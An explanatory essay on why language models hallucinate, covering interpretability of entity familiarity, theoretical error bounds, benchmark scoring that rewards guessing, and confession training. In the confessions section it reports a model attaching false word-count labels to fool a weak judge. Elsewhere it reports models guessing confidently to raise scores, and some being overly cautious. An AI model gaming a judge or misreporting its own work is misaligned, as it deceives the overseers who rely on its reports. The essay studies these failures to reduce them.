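In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity inside two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between.

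They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one responded to the film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the made-up title "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names of all four kinds.

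To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without any intervention. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they removed that feature's direction from the parameters. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it did make the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a nonexistent basketball player named Wilson Brown.

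These interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, and they had less effect on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the researchers had found the features in the base model, before any post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have attached "I don't know" to a signal that pretraining already produced. This is evidence against the claim that a lack of information can't cause a model to say it doesn't know.

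In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude by tracing circuits, which are groups of connected features that produce a particular output. By default, Claude responded that it couldn't answer, but features for familiar names switched this response off.

But a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names, not individual facts, into known and unknown. Suppose a model's training text contains a lot about a mathematician's theorems but nothing about her birthday. Her name suppresses the "I don't know" response, and the model produces a plausible date instead.

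Something like this may explain an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles. All three titles were wrong but would suit a researcher in Kalai's field. The models had apparently learned what he works on but not his dissertation's title. Nobody traced the features in those chatbots, so this explanation is a guess.

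### Why true training text still leads to false statements

The same four researchers, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, also tried to explain why models guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) proves that pretraining tends to produce false statements even if every training text is true.

The proof compares producing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Half the examples in the judging test come from the training text, and the other half are random errors from E. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues show that

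err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the chance that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half the test, so each one counts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model misjudges an error as valid when it produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. Valid texts below this threshold also add to the errors the model produces. A calibrated model produces below-threshold text as often as it appears in the training data, and if few valid texts are available, most of that output must be wrong.

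Suppose a birthday never appeared in the training text, and a model always states a date, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it and is classified as wrong. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

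### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use this result to study arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. They show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of which are about people mentioned only once. The chance that the next mention is about somebody new is then about 20%, because a source that keeps producing new names probably has many more. So about 20% of questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. The model may have memorised all 200 birthdays that appeared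 once, but their number still indicates how many others are missing.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share that appear once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples the third is about 1.5 points, so an sr of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18% if δ is 0. With only a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points and the guarantee falls to about 8%.

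The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and consist of answered questions like those users will ask. It also assumes that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues accept that real data don't meet these conditions, but they expect real error rates to be higher as a result. The theorem further assumes that the correct answers are random and independent. This could make it too pessimistic, because many real facts follow partial patterns, such as the link between people's surnames and their birthplaces.

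The most important condition is that δ is small. A model that said "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training text would make no errors about them. The bound allows this because the model would say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues say that a post-trained model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their theorem therefore explains why a base model guesses, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot has to guess.

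Models can make errors even when their training text contains the relevant facts. They have often invented references, for example, although real books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on their authors' web pages and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues think a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. They illustrate this kind of limit with language models from the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

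### The arithmetic of guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to do this thoroughly, because the scores they use to choose and compare models reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

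Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may encourage guessing, because its 10-point scale gives 5 or 6 to fair answers with problems such as factual errors, while "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

Taking points away for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining scores 0, an answer with a chance c of being right earns on average

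c − (1 − c) × L

A guess made with 30% confidence earns 0.3 points on average if wrong answers aren't penalized. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so declining is better.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
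| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Answering raises the expected score only when c is above L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also ran the models with an instruction to make their best guess, because only right answers would earn credit.

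| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini with the instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini with the instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

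GPT-5-mini was also good at choosing which questions to decline. When it could decline freely, 43% of the answers it gave were right. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

### Four models with stated penalties

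Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and be more careful elsewhere. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and checks whether its answers agree, and the system responds "I don't know" if they don't.

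The table gives average scores per question, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
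| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows why a developer might reject the check, which reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every score. However, the procedure was different in the "no penalty, rule stated" column, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, because declining is pointless without a penalty.

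At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" and so scored 0. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

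With one exception, the models declined more often each time the penalty rose, but still not often enough. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where it was far more cautious than its instructions required. Stating the incentives clearly is therefore not enough to make models decide well when to answer. Training may have left the four models prone to guessing, or their internal confidence may have been too high.

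### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

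wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all, so it is easier to think of it as a guess rate. The table compares figures that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026 with earlier ones from the same year.

| Company | April to September 2026 | October and November 2026 |
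|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

The questions changed in October, so small differences between the columns may not mean much. The rate also depends on how much reasoning a model does. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

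A low guess rate doesn't by itself show that a model recognises its ignorance, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The rate also doesn't show how many errors a user will see. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it got about 12% of all questions wrong and guessed on more than half of the 21% it couldn't answer correctly. A model with 40% accuracy and a guess rate of 25% would get more questions wrong, 15% of the total.

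Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy did not drop with the fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If the two models had learned the same facts, this would mean GPT-6 Astra mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But the newer model may also have learned more facts, and the right answers it gained that way would hide any it lost by being more cautious.

One influential ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, has started to reward models for declining to answer. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and a low guess rate for another 5%. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines 200. Its accuracy is 60%, and its guess rate is 50% because it answered half of the 400 questions it did not get right. It earns 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × (100 − 50) = 8.5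 points. If it guesses on the 200 declined questions and gets 30% of them right, its accuracy rises to 66% but its guess rate rises to 100%, so it earns only 6.6 points. If accuracy counted for the whole 15%, the same guesses would raise its score from 9.0 to 9.9.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Making models larger hardly improved their ability to decline such questions. Fine-tuning them for reasoning made them 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in maths and science, where such training is most common.

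We would expect this from the incentives argument. If every problem used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a correct answer, the model is never rewarded for replying that a problem can't be solved.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. This also suggests that the models can detect the flaw but lack a reason to decline. But a flaw in a maths problem is often visible in the question. If a shop sells 12 apples and some pears, a careful reader can tell that the total number of fruit is unknown. A question about a composer's birthplace, however, contains no sign of whether the model ever learned the answer.

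### Incentives or inability

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training objectives and incentives, not to an inherent defect of language models. Yona and colleagues suspect a deeper problem, because they doubt that a model's internal signals can separate its errors from its correct answers well enough.

The two explanations predict different results when a model starts declining more. If it has a good signal that it wasn't using, it should lose many wrong answers and few right ones. If the signal is poor, it should lose many of both. GPT-5-mini's signal was clearly useful, but its results fall between these two cases. When it declined freely, it gave almost three quarters fewer wrong answers than when it guessed on nearly everything, but also about a quarter fewer right ones.

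Yona and colleagues point to a similar pattern on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same benchmark. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors declined so often that they also gave fewer right answers. No model combined high accuracy with a low error rate.

Joglekar and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 intended to train models to admit their faults. A model answers a request and then writes a "confession", which a judge model rewards only for honesty. Confessing does not reduce the model's reward for its original answer.

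Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a model that was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. The judge was bad at counting, so these false labels could earn a good score. But in its confession, the model reported that it had not kept to the word counts. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

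According to Yona and colleagues, models learned to confess to intentional violations in this way, but the training didn't carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally. Barak and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models more often failed to confess when the fault came from confusion than when it was intentional.

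The judge may be part of the explanation, though. Barak and colleagues say that it doesn't need access to the correct answers. A judge can check a confessed miscount by recounting the words in a sentence, but it can't tell whether a birthday is wrong without the right date. The training may therefore have given models little reward for confessing to false facts, even if they had some signal that the facts were false. When Guo and colleagues used the correct answers to reward stated confidence, strongly overconfident errors became much rarer.

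Researchers could find out by training two copies of a model to confess, using a judge with the correct answers for one copy and a judge without them for the other. If only the first copy learned to confess to false claims on new questions, the original failure would have come from the training. If neither copy learned to, and probes also couldn't find the errors, Yona and colleagues' explanation would be more likely.

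Both explanations can be true. Incentives affect how confident a model has to be before it answers, and the quality of the signal determines how many right answers it withholds at that threshold. Better scoring would still reduce errors in a model with a poor signal, but that model would withhold more right answers than one with a good signal.

### Telling recognised ignorance from a learned refusal

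As with hedges, a model could learn from post-training examples to print "I don't know" whenever a name is obscure, without detecting that it lacks a fact. It would then guess less often, but it would still invent facts about famous people and decline some questions it could have answered about obscure people.

A test with real and invented composers can't show whether a model has this habit or recognises that it doesn't know the answer, because the model could pass by recognising the names alone. Researchers would need to vary how familiar a name is separately from whether the fact is present. They could invent 400 composers and add the same number of articles about each to a model's pretraining text, so that all the names became about equally familiar. The articles would give the birthplaces of a random 200 composers, and for the other 200 they would instead give the city where the composer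 studied.

After post-training the model on unrelated examples, the researchers would ask it about all 400 birthplaces. They would first use multiple-choice questions to confirm that it had learned the 200 birthplaces in the articles. If the model can recognise that it lacks a fact, it should answer the questions about the composers whose birthplaces it learned and decline the rest. If its refusals depend only on how familiar a name is, it should decline equally often for both groups. A model that relied on familiarity might also give the city where a composer studied as the birthplace. Training a second model with the two groups swapped would show whether some names attract more refusals regardless of which group they are in.

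The researchers could then remove "I don't know" from the test and let the model either answer or search, with a small penalty for searching. Having learned to say the phrase would not help the model here. A model that recognised its ignorance would search for the 200 missing birthplaces and answer the other questions directly.
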